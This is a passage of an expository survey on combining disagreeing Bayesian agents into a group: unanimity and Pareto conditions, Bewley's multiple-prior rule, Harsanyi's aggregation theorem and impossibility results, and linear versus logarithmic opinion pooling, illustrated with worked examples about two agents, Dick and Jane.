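# Combining Bayesian Agents Who Disagree: When a Group's Beliefs and Preferences Stay Imprecise

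## Bayesian agents, unanimity and incomplete preferences

Bayesian decision theory describes an agent by a probability distribution, which represents how likely the agent thinks each possibility is, and a utility function, which represents how much it values each outcome. A Bayesian agent ranks its options by expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it receives evidence. Its prior is its probability distribution before it receives that evidence.

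The theory describes a single agent, but groups make many decisions: doctors treating one patient, the directors of a company, people who want one AI system to act for all of them. Suppose each member is a Bayesian agent and their priors differ. The obvious ranking for the group contains exactly the preferences that all members share. This unanimity ranking usually has gaps, pairs of options that it leaves unordered, whereas a Bayesian agent's ranking has none. The group could try to close the gaps by adopting one probability distribution and one utility function. But a 1989 theorem shows that when two members differ in both belief and taste, every such model of the group overrides some preference they share, unless it copies one of them. The questions of what a group has to give up to act as one agent, and whether anything pushes it towards a single prior, go back to the economist John Harsanyi's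 1955 theorem on group utility.

### States, acts and expected utility

A state is one way the uncertain part of the world might turn out. An outcome is what someone ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state: buying a raffle ticket yields a prize in the states where its number comes up and a small loss in the rest. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, write *S* for the set of states and *f*(*s*) for the outcome of act *f* in state *s*. If *p*(*s*) is the agent's probability for the state and *u* its utility function, the expected utility of the act is

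$$EU(f)=\sum_{s\in S} p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

The agent weakly prefers *f* to *g*, meaning it finds *f* at least as good, when *EU*(*f*) ≥ *EU*(*g*). It strictly prefers *f* when *EU*(*f*) > *EU*(*g*) and is indifferent when the two are equal.

Utilities represent more than a ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the scale could instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4 and leave her preferences unchanged. For the same reason, her utilities can't be compared with anyone else's as they stand,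 so a group that wants to add up its members' utilities must first agree on how to convert between their scales.

A ranking by expected utility is always complete, meaning that for every pair of acts the agent weakly prefers one to the other, because any two numbers can be ordered. It is also transitive, meaning that if *f* is at least as good as *g* and *g* is at least as good as *h*, then *f* is at least as good as *h*. A unanimity ranking inherits transitivity from the members' rankings, but not completeness.

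### What Dick and Jane agree on

Two conditions define what it means for a group to respect its members' agreement. The weak Pareto condition requires the group to strictly prefer one act to another if every member does. The strong Pareto condition requires this even if only one member strictly prefers the first act, as long as no member prefers the second.

Dick and Jane form a group of two. Dick gives an event E probability .1 and Jane gives it .3. For now they have the same utility function, linear in money, so expected utility is just expected money. Someone offers the pair a ticket that pays 1 dollar if E happens and nothing otherwise. At price *q*, buying it has an expected gain of .1 − *q* by Dick's probabilities and .3 − *q* by Jane's.

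| Price of the ticket | Dick's expected gain | Jane's expected gain | Unanimity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | +.05 | +.25 | buying is better |
| .10 | 0 | +.20 | buying is better, by strong Pareto only |
| .20 | −.10 | +.10 | none |
| .30 | −.20 | 0 | not buying is better, by strong Pareto only |
| .40 | −.30 | −.10 | not buying is better |

At prices below .10, both Jane and Dick want to buy the ticket, and above .30 both want to sell one. At prices in between, Jane wants to buy and Dick does not, so the group has no ranking. The width of this range equals the difference between their probabilities for E.

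Having no ranking differs from a tie, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie. Suppose buying and not buying were equally good for the group at a price of .20. Both members agree that buying at .19 is better than buying at .20, so buying at .19 would have to be better than not buying. But Dick still expects to lose 9 cents at .19, and the two options remain unranked until the price falls to .10. Jane on her own is indifferent at a price of .30, and a one-cent discount would make her prefer buying.

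Philosophers apply the same test to single persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it seem better than the musical one. Some object that one career may be better without the chooser being able to tell, or that "better" may be a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". Ruth Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The first two objections have little force for Dick and Jane, since each has a precise view, everyone knows both views, and the gap in the group's ranking follows from how the ranking is defined. Those objections would matter only if someone held that the group has a true ranking of its own, beyond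 what its members share.

### Bewley's rule

The economist Truman Bewley proposed, in a working paper of 1986, a way for one agent to have preferences with gaps of this kind. The agent keeps a single utility function but holds a set of priors *P*, several probability distributions at once, and ranks two acts only when all of them agree. Kurata and Nakamura write it as

$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad \text{for all } p \in P,$$

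where the sign on the left means "at least as good as". If *P* contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains Dick's and Jane's, it is their unanimity ranking, line for line.

Nothing changes if *P* also takes in every probability between .1 and .3. Let *D*(*p*) be the difference in expected utility between two acts under the distribution *p*. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so for any weight λ between 0 and 1,

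$$D(\lambda p_1+(1-\lambda)p_2)=\lambda D(p_1)+(1-\lambda)D(p_2).$$

If both terms on the right are at least zero, so is the left side. So when two priors agree on how to rank two acts, every weighted average of them agrees too. Comparisons of two acts therefore cannot reveal whether the group holds only the two priors or their whole convex hull, which also includes all their weighted averages. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) uses the hull for this purpose, and treats a society that decides by unanimity as one decision maker with Bewley's preferences.

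Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show how such an agent differs from a Bayesian. They keep transitivity, some continuity and dominance conditions, and the independence axiom, by which mixing two acts in equal proportion with the same third act never changes their order. They require completeness only among sure outcomes. A ranking meets these conditions exactly when it follows Bewley's rule for some utility function and some closed convex set of priors, and the set is unique. An agent that drops completeness for uncertain acts therefore loses its single prior but keeps the rest of the Bayesian model.

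### When tastes differ as well

Bewley's rule uses a single utility function, so it cannot represent every group. If Dick prefers tea to coffee and Jane prefers coffee to tea, the group does not rank the two, even when each outcome is certain. No set of priors can produce this incompleteness, because probabilities do not affect how certain outcomes are ranked.

Adding a separate set of utility functions does not repair the rule. Suppose the ticket instead yields a painting if E happens, and both members value money as before. Dick would pay 3 dollars for the painting, and Jane would pay only 1. The ticket is then worth .1 × 3 = .30 to Dick and .3 × 1 = .30 to Jane, so at a price of .20 they both want it. But if we combine Dick's probability with Jane's utility, a pair that neither member holds, the ticket is worth only .10. A rule that required every pairing of a probability with a utility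 to give the same ranking would therefore leave the group without a ranking even though its members agree. So the group model has to be a set of probability–utility pairs, each joining a member's beliefs to that member's own tastes.

The group also cannot fill in the space between the pairs, though it could between priors. An agent halfway between the two pairs, with probability .2 and a value of 2 for the painting, would pay up to .40 for the ticket. It would buy at .35, a price that Dick and Jane both refuse.

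### Different information and different priors

Nothing so far depends on why Dick says .1 and Jane .3. The reason matters a good deal for whether talking would help.

Suppose both began at .2, and each has since learned something the other has not. Bayes' rule sets the new probability of E, given evidence *X*, at *p*(E and *X*)/*p*(*X*). The rule is easiest to apply in odds, the probability of E divided by the probability of not-E. Evidence multiplies the odds by a factor equal to the probability of the evidence if E is true divided by its probability if E is false. Dick's evidence moved his odds from 1/4 to 1/9, a factor of 4/9. Jane's moved hers from 1/4 to 3/7, a factor of 12/7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether E is true, sharing them brings both members to odds of 4/21, a probability of .16, and removes both the disagreement and the gap in the ranking.

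Suppose instead that .1 and .3 are their priors, and that they both see a test result four times as likely if E is true as if E is false. Dick moves to about .31 and Jane to about .63. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their probabilities are further apart than before. Jane's odds started at nearly four times Dick's, and they will stay at that multiple whatever the two learn together, so long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is if E is true and if E is false.

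Enough evidence shrinks the difference. After ten independent results of that kind, both are above .9999, and the remaining disagreement will rarely affect a decision. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* reports more generally that increasing evidence makes agents almost certain of the truth and brings a community towards consensus, in a sense that depends on the community's size. However, groups often have to act well before then, and a member who started with a probability of exactly zero would never change it.

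Shared evidence can even create disagreement where there was none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses a puzzle by Roger White that can be applied to Dick and Jane. Someone who knows whether E is true takes a fair coin and writes the true one of "E" and "not E" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They cover the markings that distinguish heads from tails, then toss the coin. Before seeing the result, Dick and Jane both give heads probability .5. The coin lands with "E" showing, so it landed heads exactly if E is true. Dick's probability for heads therefore drops to .1 and Jane's to .3, though neither has made a mistake.

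### Ranking and choosing

Dick and Jane must buy the ticket at .20 or decline it without waiting for their opinions to converge. On the view that many economists favour, preference is choice, so whichever they do counts as their preference and their preferences are automatically complete. But this changes what "preference" means. The pair had to do something, and it would be odd to infer from what they did that both now think it better.

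Gilboa and colleagues represent justifiable preferences and final choices with separate relations. The first, which may be incomplete, holds the preferences that a decision maker can justify to others. The second is complete and holds the choices eventually made. They derive the second from the first mainly through the maxmin rule, which scores each act by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. A group that follows this rule neither buys nor sells at any price between .10 and .30. At .20, for example, buying and selling both score −.10. As Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge, critics often find it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst case alone. If the second relation has to satisfy independence, the set shrinks to one prior chosen from within it. Dick and Jane could then settle on a number between .1 and .3 and behave as a single Bayesian agent. As long as their tastes are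 the same, this violates no preference they share, though the axioms give no reason to choose, say, .17 over .22.

With three options the choice rules come apart further. Let Dick and Jane buy the original ticket at .20, sell one at .20, or take 1 cent to stay out. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast three rules, all of which reject an option when some other has higher expected utility under every prior:

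- Maximality rejects nothing else. It allows all three options here, since none beats another in both members' eyes.
- E-admissibility allows an option only if it is the best of all those on offer under at least one prior in the set. Jane's prior favours buying and Dick's favours selling. Staying out is best only for someone near .2, so it passes if the group holds the whole range and fails if it holds just the two priors.
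- Gamma-maximin, the maxmin rule under another name, picks staying out.

Taking the convex hull does not affect any comparison between two acts, but it can affect a choice among three or more. Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, concludes that a theory of consensus should not start from pairwise rankings. The paper proposes that a team with a common utility function reject every option that all its members would reject. This seems too strict in the case of Dick and Jane, since it rules out the only option on which neither expects a loss. The rule seems more reasonable in Seidenfeld's own example, because the option that no expert would pick involves paying to learn the weather in China before choosing a patient's drug.

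Doctors have separated ranking from choice in practice. Seidenfeld describes a trial, published by Joseph Kadane in 1996, that compared verapamil and nitroprusside for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery. The researchers elicited five experts' opinions on how 16 types of patient would respond, and updated all five sets of opinions as results came in. If the five agreed on the better drug for a new patient, the patient received it. Otherwise, a different rule assigned the patient to whichever drug would make the trial most informative, for instance by evening out the number of patients on each.

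## 1955 to 1982: a group utility, and the first trouble with group beliefs

If the members of a group agree on the probabilities and differ only in their tastes, the group can act as one Bayesian agent without overriding any preference they all share. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Over the next 25 years, economists and philosophers worked out what happens to this result when the members' probabilities differ too.

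### Harsanyi's theorem

The members in Harsanyi's theorem rank lotteries, which give each outcome a stated probability. The probabilities come with the lottery, as they do at a roulette table, so nobody disputes them. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the assumptions:

- Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks them by expected utility.
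- The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and it meets the strong Pareto condition.

There are then positive weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery ℓ,

$$W(\ell)=a_1U_1(\ell)+\dots+a_nU_n(\ell)+b,$$

where *U*ᵢ is the expected utility of member *i* and *W* is that of the group. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with the indifference condition alone. The formula still holds, but a weight may then be zero or negative.

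The proof starts with the list of expected utilities that a lottery gives the members. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too, and *W* can depend only on the list. If a mixture gives one lottery with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, each member's utility for the mixture is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. The same is true of the group's utility. The function from lists to group utilities therefore preserves these weighted averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

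Suppose Dick and Jane are planning an outing. Dick values a concert at 10 and a hike at 0, Jane values the hike at 10 and the concert at 0, and both value a film at 4. A group that wanted to protect whoever does worse might score each outing by the lower of the two utilities and maximise the expected score. It would choose the film, which scores 4, over a coin toss between the concert and the hike, which scores 0. But Dick and Jane would both prefer the coin toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5.

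Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent how people rank lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is, though this leaves the theorem intact as a result about preferences. The economist Peter Diamond objected to one of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a group can either give a prize to Dick or toss a coin for it between Dick and Jane. An equally weighted sum of their utilities ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the toss better because it gives Jane a chance, and concluded that a group need not maximise expected utility. Harsanyi replied that a prior lottery had already decided who would be in Dick's position and who in Jane's.

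### Where the shared probability enters

The proof uses the same λ for everyone. If a coin decides between the concert and the hike, for example, Dick, Jane and the group all average the values of the two outings with weights of one half. Suppose instead that they go on the hike if the event E happens and to the concert otherwise, and that Dick gives E probability .1 while Jane gives it .3. This gamble is worth .9 × 10 = 9 to Dick and .3 × 10 = 3 to Jane. Both prefer it to a lottery with an agreed 80 per cent chance of the concert and 20 per cent chance of the hike, which is worth 8 to Dick and 2 to Jane. But a group that weights Dick and Jane equally values both outings the same, so it is indifferent between the gamble and the lottery whatever probability it gives E.

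Mongin and Pivato trace the difficulty to the algebra. The weighted sum of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities for an act *f* is

$$\sum_s \big[a_D\,p_D(s)\,u_D(f(s))+a_J\,p_J(s)\,u_J(f(s))\big].$$

The group is a Bayesian agent only if this can be written as one probability times one utility in each state. If the members share a probability distribution *p*, it factors out, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they share a utility function instead, that factors out, leaving a weighted average of their probabilities. When two members differ in both, neither factors out, and Mongin later turned this observation into a general impossibility theorem.

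### Savage's exemption for groups

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived an individual's probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. His first axiom requires these preferences to form a complete and transitive ordering. Savage held that this requirement applies to a person but not to a group, and suggested a rule that lets a group choose without such an ordering.

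The rule is for members who share a utility function but differ in their probabilities. A member's regret for an act is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best act on offer, by that member's own probabilities:

$$R_i(f)=\max_g EU_i(g)-EU_i(f).$$

The group picks the act that minimizes the largest regret of any member. Suppose Dick and Jane can buy the 1-dollar ticket on E for .19, or do nothing. They may also be able to sell such a ticket for .20.

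| Act | Dick's expected gain | Jane's expected gain | Largest regret if selling is not an option | Largest regret if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at .19 | −.09 | +.11 | .09 | .19 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | .11 | .11 |
| Sell at .20 | +.10 | −.10 | – | .21 |

Without the option to sell, the group buys. With it, the group does nothing. No fixed ranking of the three acts produces both choices.

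The rule never overrides a strict preference that all members share, because every member would regret the worse act more. It also lets members keep their own probabilities. But the group's choice depends on which other options are available, and members can exploit this. Dick, who doesn't want to buy, can prevent the purchase by proposing a sale that the group will not make.

### Hylland and Zeckhauser

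Could a group avoid this by adopting a rule that always produces one probability distribution and one utility function? Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied rules of this kind. The input is a profile, a list of every member's probabilities and utilities, and the group then maximises expected utility using the output. They impose three main conditions:

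- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses an act when every member prefers another available one.

They also use a version of the independence condition from Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. They prove that a rule for beliefs meets all the conditions only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one member's probabilities always become the group's.

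A group has reason to keep its beliefs separate from its values. A city considering a flood barrier might get the probability of a flood from hydrologists and the value of the protected land from residents. The residents' love for their homes should not affect the forecast.

Dick and Jane's case shows why the separation is so costly. Suppose the rule combines their probabilities for E, .1 and .3, into .2. This works when both care only about money. But the rule for beliefs cannot take account of tastes, so it must also give .2 when Dick wants the concert and Jane the hike. Consider again the gamble that yields the hike if E happens and the concert otherwise, worth 9 to Dick and 3 to Jane:

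- If the group values the two outings equally, it fails as before.
- If it values the concert more, offer it a lottery with an 85 per cent chance of the concert and a 15 per cent chance of the hike. The lottery is worth 8.5 to Dick and 1.5 to Jane, so both prefer the gamble. The group prefers the lottery, because by its own probability the gamble has only an 80 per cent chance of the concert.
- If it values the hike more, offer it a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of the concert and a 25 per cent chance of the hike, worth 7.5 and 2.5. Both members again prefer the gamble, but the group gives the gamble only a 20 per cent chance of the hike and chooses the lottery.

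The same argument excludes every number strictly between .1 and .3. A number outside that range fails when both members care only about money, since the group would then refuse some bets that both want. The only remaining choices are Dick's probability and Jane's. A rule that could take account of tastes could use .2 when Dick and Jane want the same things and one member's probability when they don't.

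Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler cite this theorem among the results showing that Harsanyi's aggregation fails when beliefs differ. However, the theorem is about rules, and a rule fails if it gives a bad result for even one profile. Every non-dictatorial rule would therefore override the agreement of some possible set of members, but a particular group can't conclude from this that it is such a set. If its members share a utility function, for example, averaging their probabilities respects all their shared preferences. The 1989 theorem is stronger in this respect, because it starts from two given members.

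### Hammond on welfare before and after the event

Economists who study markets met the same conflict when they asked how society should judge its members' gambles. Mongin (2019) explains two approaches in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*. The *ex ante* approach applies the Pareto condition to people's preferences between uncertain acts, and so respects their probabilities as well as their tastes. The *ex post* approach applies it only to their preferences in each state, once the uncertainty is over, and has society weigh the states using its own probabilities.

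Suppose Dick and Jane have 25 dollars each, and each values their own money at its square root, so both dislike risk. They agree that Dick will pay Jane 9 dollars if E happens and Jane will pay Dick 2.25 dollars if it doesn't.

| | Dick's utility | Jane's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Bet, E happens | 4 | 5.83 | 9.83 |
| Bet, E does not happen | 5.22 | 4.77 | 9.99 |

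Dick expects a utility of 5.10 from the bet and Jane expects 5.09, so both want it, and an *ex ante* judge would allow it. An *ex post* judge who adds their utilities with equal weights would stop it without having to decide how likely E is, because the bet lowers the sum in both states.

Hammond summarizes his 1981 paper on the subject in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*. He found that if society's probabilities or attitude to risk differ from those of individuals, its judgement of welfare will not respect the trades they want to make in claims that pay out only in certain states. A complete set of markets in such claims will therefore not reach the *ex post* optimum. To reach it, a government would have to make lump-sum transfers in each period that depend on the state. Ordinary markets could then achieve the optimum, given a technical condition on how people's utilities depend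 on time.

Hammond preferred the *ex post* approach. The usual defence is that nobody can call a taste incorrect, but evidence can show that a probability is badly off, and two people's agreement to bet is no evidence that either has the right probability. Mongin and Pivato report an objection from Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that what counts as an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Jane's 9 dollars is an outcome in the table, but what the money will buy next year is uncertain, so a more detailed description would make it another gamble. In their argument, an *ex post* judge who keeps refining the outcomes switches back and forth between two options. The approach also requires society to have a probability distribution. Hammond suggested in the interview that some separate procedure could derive it from the members' own distributions.

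### Levi: one standard for persons and groups

Savage exempted groups from a requirement that he thought binding on individuals, and the philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this double standard. In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), Levi counts as an agent anything whose choices we can properly criticise by norms of rational choice, whether person, animal, automaton or institution. The economist James Buchanan had argued that a group has values only if it exists as an organism apart from its members, and that its members' values are then irrelevant to the group's rationality. Levi replied that economists themselves treat families and firms as agents, and that a group can aim at its members' welfare just as a person can aim at someone else's.

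If one standard applies to both, either groups need a complete ordering too or individuals don't. Levi chose the second option, and supported it with a puzzle about individual choice by the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 1 red, 89 white and 10 blue balls, and a person faces two choices:

| Choice | Option | Red (1) | White (89) | Blue (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
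| | B | 0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Second | C | $1 million | 0 | $1 million |
| | D | 0 | 0 | $5 million |

Many sensible people choose A over B and D over C, though no utility function makes both choices uniquely best. Let *x* be the utility gained in going from nothing to 1 million, and *y* the gain in going from 1 million to 5 million. A beats B exactly when *x* is more than ten times *y*, and C beats D under the same condition. Levi suggested that these people may not have settled whether *x*/*y* is above or below ten. Expected utility then doesn't decide either choice, so they choose on other grounds, such as A's guaranteed million, without preferring A to B. This account is coherent, but it fits only people who are undecided about the ratio. Someone who firmly prefers A to B and D to C still violates Savage's axioms.

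Levi had worked out the theory behind this in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). It represents an agent's unresolved conflict by a convex set of probability distributions *P* and a convex set of utility functions *U*. The sets are convex because an agent who has not yet resolved a conflict has no grounds for ruling out the compromises. The E-admissibility test is Levi's, and its full form covers tastes as well as beliefs: some *p* in *P* and some *u* in *U* must make the act *f* the best in the menu *M*, so that

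$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))\quad\text{for all } g\in M.$$

The agent may choose only E-admissible acts. If several pass, it can apply a further test, for instance by comparing their worst outcomes.

The order of the tests matters. Suppose again that Dick and Jane can buy the ticket at .20, sell one at .20 or stay out, but that staying out now costs them 1 cent instead of earning them 1. Under the maxmin rule, they still stay out. E-admissibility excludes staying out because, whatever the probability of E, either buying or selling at least breaks even in expectation. The group then compares worst outcomes and buys, since buying can lose only 20 cents and selling can lose 80. It buys even though Dick expects to lose 10 cents and the group does not rank buying above selling.

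Levi thought that a group may sometimes have good reason to resolve a conflict by comparing its members' utilities, or even by following the ranking of a few of them. He read Arrow's theorem as a case where the conditions rule out every way of resolving a conflict, yet Arrow still requires a resolution. But when a group leaves its conflicts open in Levi's way, the test can permit an act that every member rejects, because it combines any probability in *P* with any utility in *U*. Critics pressed this objection from 1989.

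## From 1961: averaging probabilities or keeping the whole range

If the members of a group want the same things and differ only in their probabilities, the obvious way to give the group a single prior is to average theirs. In 1961 the statistician Mervyn Stone called such an average an "opinion pool", and a "democratic" one if everyone has the same weight. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, note that Bruno de Finetti had independently proposed averaging in 1954. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later used equal weights in a study of how often reactors have accidents. But probabilities can be averaged in more than one way, and Levi and others argued that a group need not average them at all.

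### Two kinds of average

A linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities, where each member *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and the weights add up to 1. Dick gives E probability .1 and Jane gives it .3, so with equal weights the pooled probability is .2.

A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average in each state and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

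$$p(s)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}}{\sum_t \prod_i p_i(t)^{w_i}}.$$

For Dick and Jane, the geometric averages are √(.1 × .3) ≈ .173 for E and √(.9 × .7) ≈ .794 for not-E. These sum to .967, and dividing .173 by that sum gives E a probability of about .179.

The two pools differ most when someone is nearly certain. If Dick gives a state probability zero, a logarithmic pool also gives it zero, whatever Jane thinks. If every state gets a zero from someone, the formula divides by zero and the group has no probabilities.

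Averaging has a statistical advantage over picking a member at random. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe three people who guess that a 91-kilogram marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms. Their squared errors average 31.3, but the squared error of their average guess is 21.8. The difference always equals the variance of the guesses, so the arithmetic average does better whenever people disagree.

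### Agreement event by event

It seems reasonable for a group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Their opinions about global temperature, for instance, should not affect the group's probability that a coin lands heads. Kevin McConway, and separately Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, proved in 1981 that only linear pools satisfy this condition if the same pooling function applies to every event.

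To see why, let *G* be the function that turns the members' probabilities into the group's. Take two events that cannot both happen, to which member *i* gives probabilities *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. Everyone's probability that one or the other happens is the sum of the two, and the group's must be as well:

$$G(a_1+b_1,\dots,a_n+b_n)=G(a_1,\dots,a_n)+G(b_1,\dots,b_n).$$

Since *G* is never negative, it must be a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1 because the group must give probability 1 to any event that everyone considers certain. The proof needs at least three mutually exclusive events. With only E and not-E, the equation requires only that the group's two probabilities sum to 1, a condition that a logarithmic pool also satisfies.

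With three states, a logarithmic pool can change a probability that everyone agrees on. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan both give probability 1/2 to a dry day. Rodrigo gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and Stefan does the reverse. Their logarithmic pool gives a dry day about .515, because geometric averaging lowers the total probability of the two rain states, on which they disagree, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then raises that of a dry day. Each of them would expect to lose a cent on a ticket that costs 51 cents and pays 1 dollar if the day is dry, but a group that uses the pool would buy it.

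So logarithmic pooling can violate the weak Pareto condition even when members have identical tastes. Linear pooling never does, since expected utility under an average of the priors is the average of the members' expected utilities. Elkin and Pettigrew use a theorem of Mongin's to show that linear pooling is the only rule returning a single distribution that never violates the condition.

### Before and after evidence

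Dick and Jane now see the test result from earlier, which is four times as likely if E is true as if E is false. The result raises their probabilities for E to .31 and .63, which average to .47. Had they averaged first, it would have raised the group's probability from .2 to .5. A ticket on E at .48 is therefore a good buy for the group only if they pooled before the test. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company board whose liability depends on how probable it thought an injury was. A court that used linear pooling could find the board liable or not, depending on whether it averaged or updated first.

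In 1964 the statistician Albert Madansky called a rule "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference, provided that everyone agrees on how likely the evidence is in each state. Linear pools with fixed weights meet this condition in general only if one member has all the weight. Logarithmic pools always meet it, as Christian Genest showed in 1984. If *o*_D and *o*_J are Dick's and Jane's odds for E, evidence that multiplies both by a factor *L* changes the pooled odds to

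$$(L\,o_D)^{w_D}(L\,o_J)^{w_J}=L^{\,w_D+w_J}\,o_D^{w_D}\,o_J^{w_J}.$$

The weights sum to 1, so the pooled odds also grow by the factor *L*, and the group arrives at .466 in either order. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that a pool of this form fails if its weights sum to anything else. With weights of 1 each, for example, the group would count the test twice.

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proved that a group must pool its beliefs logarithmically if it always updates by Bayes' rule and recomputes its beliefs and values from the members' current ones. The theorem excludes the case of just two states. It also assumes some continuity and requires the group to respect unanimous preferences only when the members' beliefs are identical.

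Linear pooling can follow Bayes' rule if the weights change. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that the group must multiply each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to the evidence, and then rescale. Suppose the test result has probability .8 if E is true and .2 if it is false. Dick gave this result probability .26 and Jane gave it .38, so their weights move from .5 each to .41 and .59. With these weights, their updated probabilities for E, .31 and .63, average to .5, as Bayes' rule requires. Elkin and Pettigrew think this shift is sensible because Jane made the better prediction, so they doubt that a group should want to be externally Bayesian.

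Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, shares the doubt. Alice gives probability .9 to no outbreak of a disease and .1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain it is mild. Averaging their updated probabilities gives mild and severe equal probability. Averaging before updating gives mild only 1/11, and Yang agrees that it should get less than half, since Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely. Yang also proves that if a rule respects the experts' shared preferences, values an act more highly whenever they all do, and gives the same result whether updating comes before or after aggregation, it must copy a single expert. The conflict disappears if the order must be irrelevant only when the experts gave the evidence the same probability. Raiffa's formula then leaves the weights unchanged, and the resulting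 rule is linear pooling.

Dick and Jane could avoid both problems by averaging once, at the start, and then updating only the group's distribution. This distribution would always be some weighted average of their current probabilities, so while their tastes remain the same, the group would never override a preference they share. But Dick would have to accept in advance that he will lose influence whenever Jane predicts better. The group would also have to remember its weights, because nobody could work them out from Dick and Jane's current probabilities.

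### Irrelevant information

Let A be the event that a patient is allergic to a drug, and S the event that it is snowing in Beijing. Dick gives each event probability .2 and Jane gives each .8. Both consider the events independent, so the probability that both happen is .04 for Dick and .64 for Jane. An equally weighted linear pool gives A and S .5 each, but gives both together .34, where independence would require .25. Learning that it is snowing therefore raises the group's probability of an allergy from .5 to .68. This happens because the weights shift again, this time toward Jane, who thought snow more likely than Dick did and also thinks an allergy more likely.

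In Seidenfeld's example, averaging probabilities leads a group to pay for a weather report before treating a patient. If one drug suits allergic patients and another suits the rest, the pooled distribution gives a .5 chance of choosing correctly without the report and .68 with it. But Dick and Jane each think they have a .8 chance of choosing correctly if they ignore the weather, and only .68 if they follow it.

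Lehrer and Wagner regarded such dependencies as harmless. Elkin and Wheeler reply with a betting argument. Suppose the group uses the linear pool but still treats A and S as independent. It then has two prices for a ticket on each combination of the events, one from the pool and one from multiplying .5 by .5. A gambler can buy the tickets on "both" and "neither" at .25 each, and the other two at the pool's price of .16 each. The four tickets cost .82 in total, and exactly one of them will pay 1.

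However, a group can lose money this way only if it quotes both prices. If it gives up the judgement of independence, all its prices come from one distribution and no set of bets guarantees a loss. Elkin and Wheeler answer that the group would then pay for information that all its members consider useless, which is still a cost, though less dramatic than a guaranteed loss.

It is sometimes right to give up independence. In another of their examples, two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and 1 white or the reverse. One person is sure that most of the balls are red and the other is sure that most are white, so each thinks that a draw from one urn gives no information about the other. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from one urn should make both of them expect red from the other. A linear pool does this, raising the probability of the second red ball from .5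 to .98. Elkin and Wheeler therefore ask a group to preserve independence only if its members still believe in it after learning that they disagree.

A logarithmic pool gives "allergy and snow" a probability of exactly .25. But if Dick and Jane also disagree about what else is true when both events happen, this pool too can make the two events dependent. No rule that returns a single distribution can both preserve independence and set each event's probability using only the members' probabilities for that event, unless it always returns one member's distribution.

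### Keeping every average

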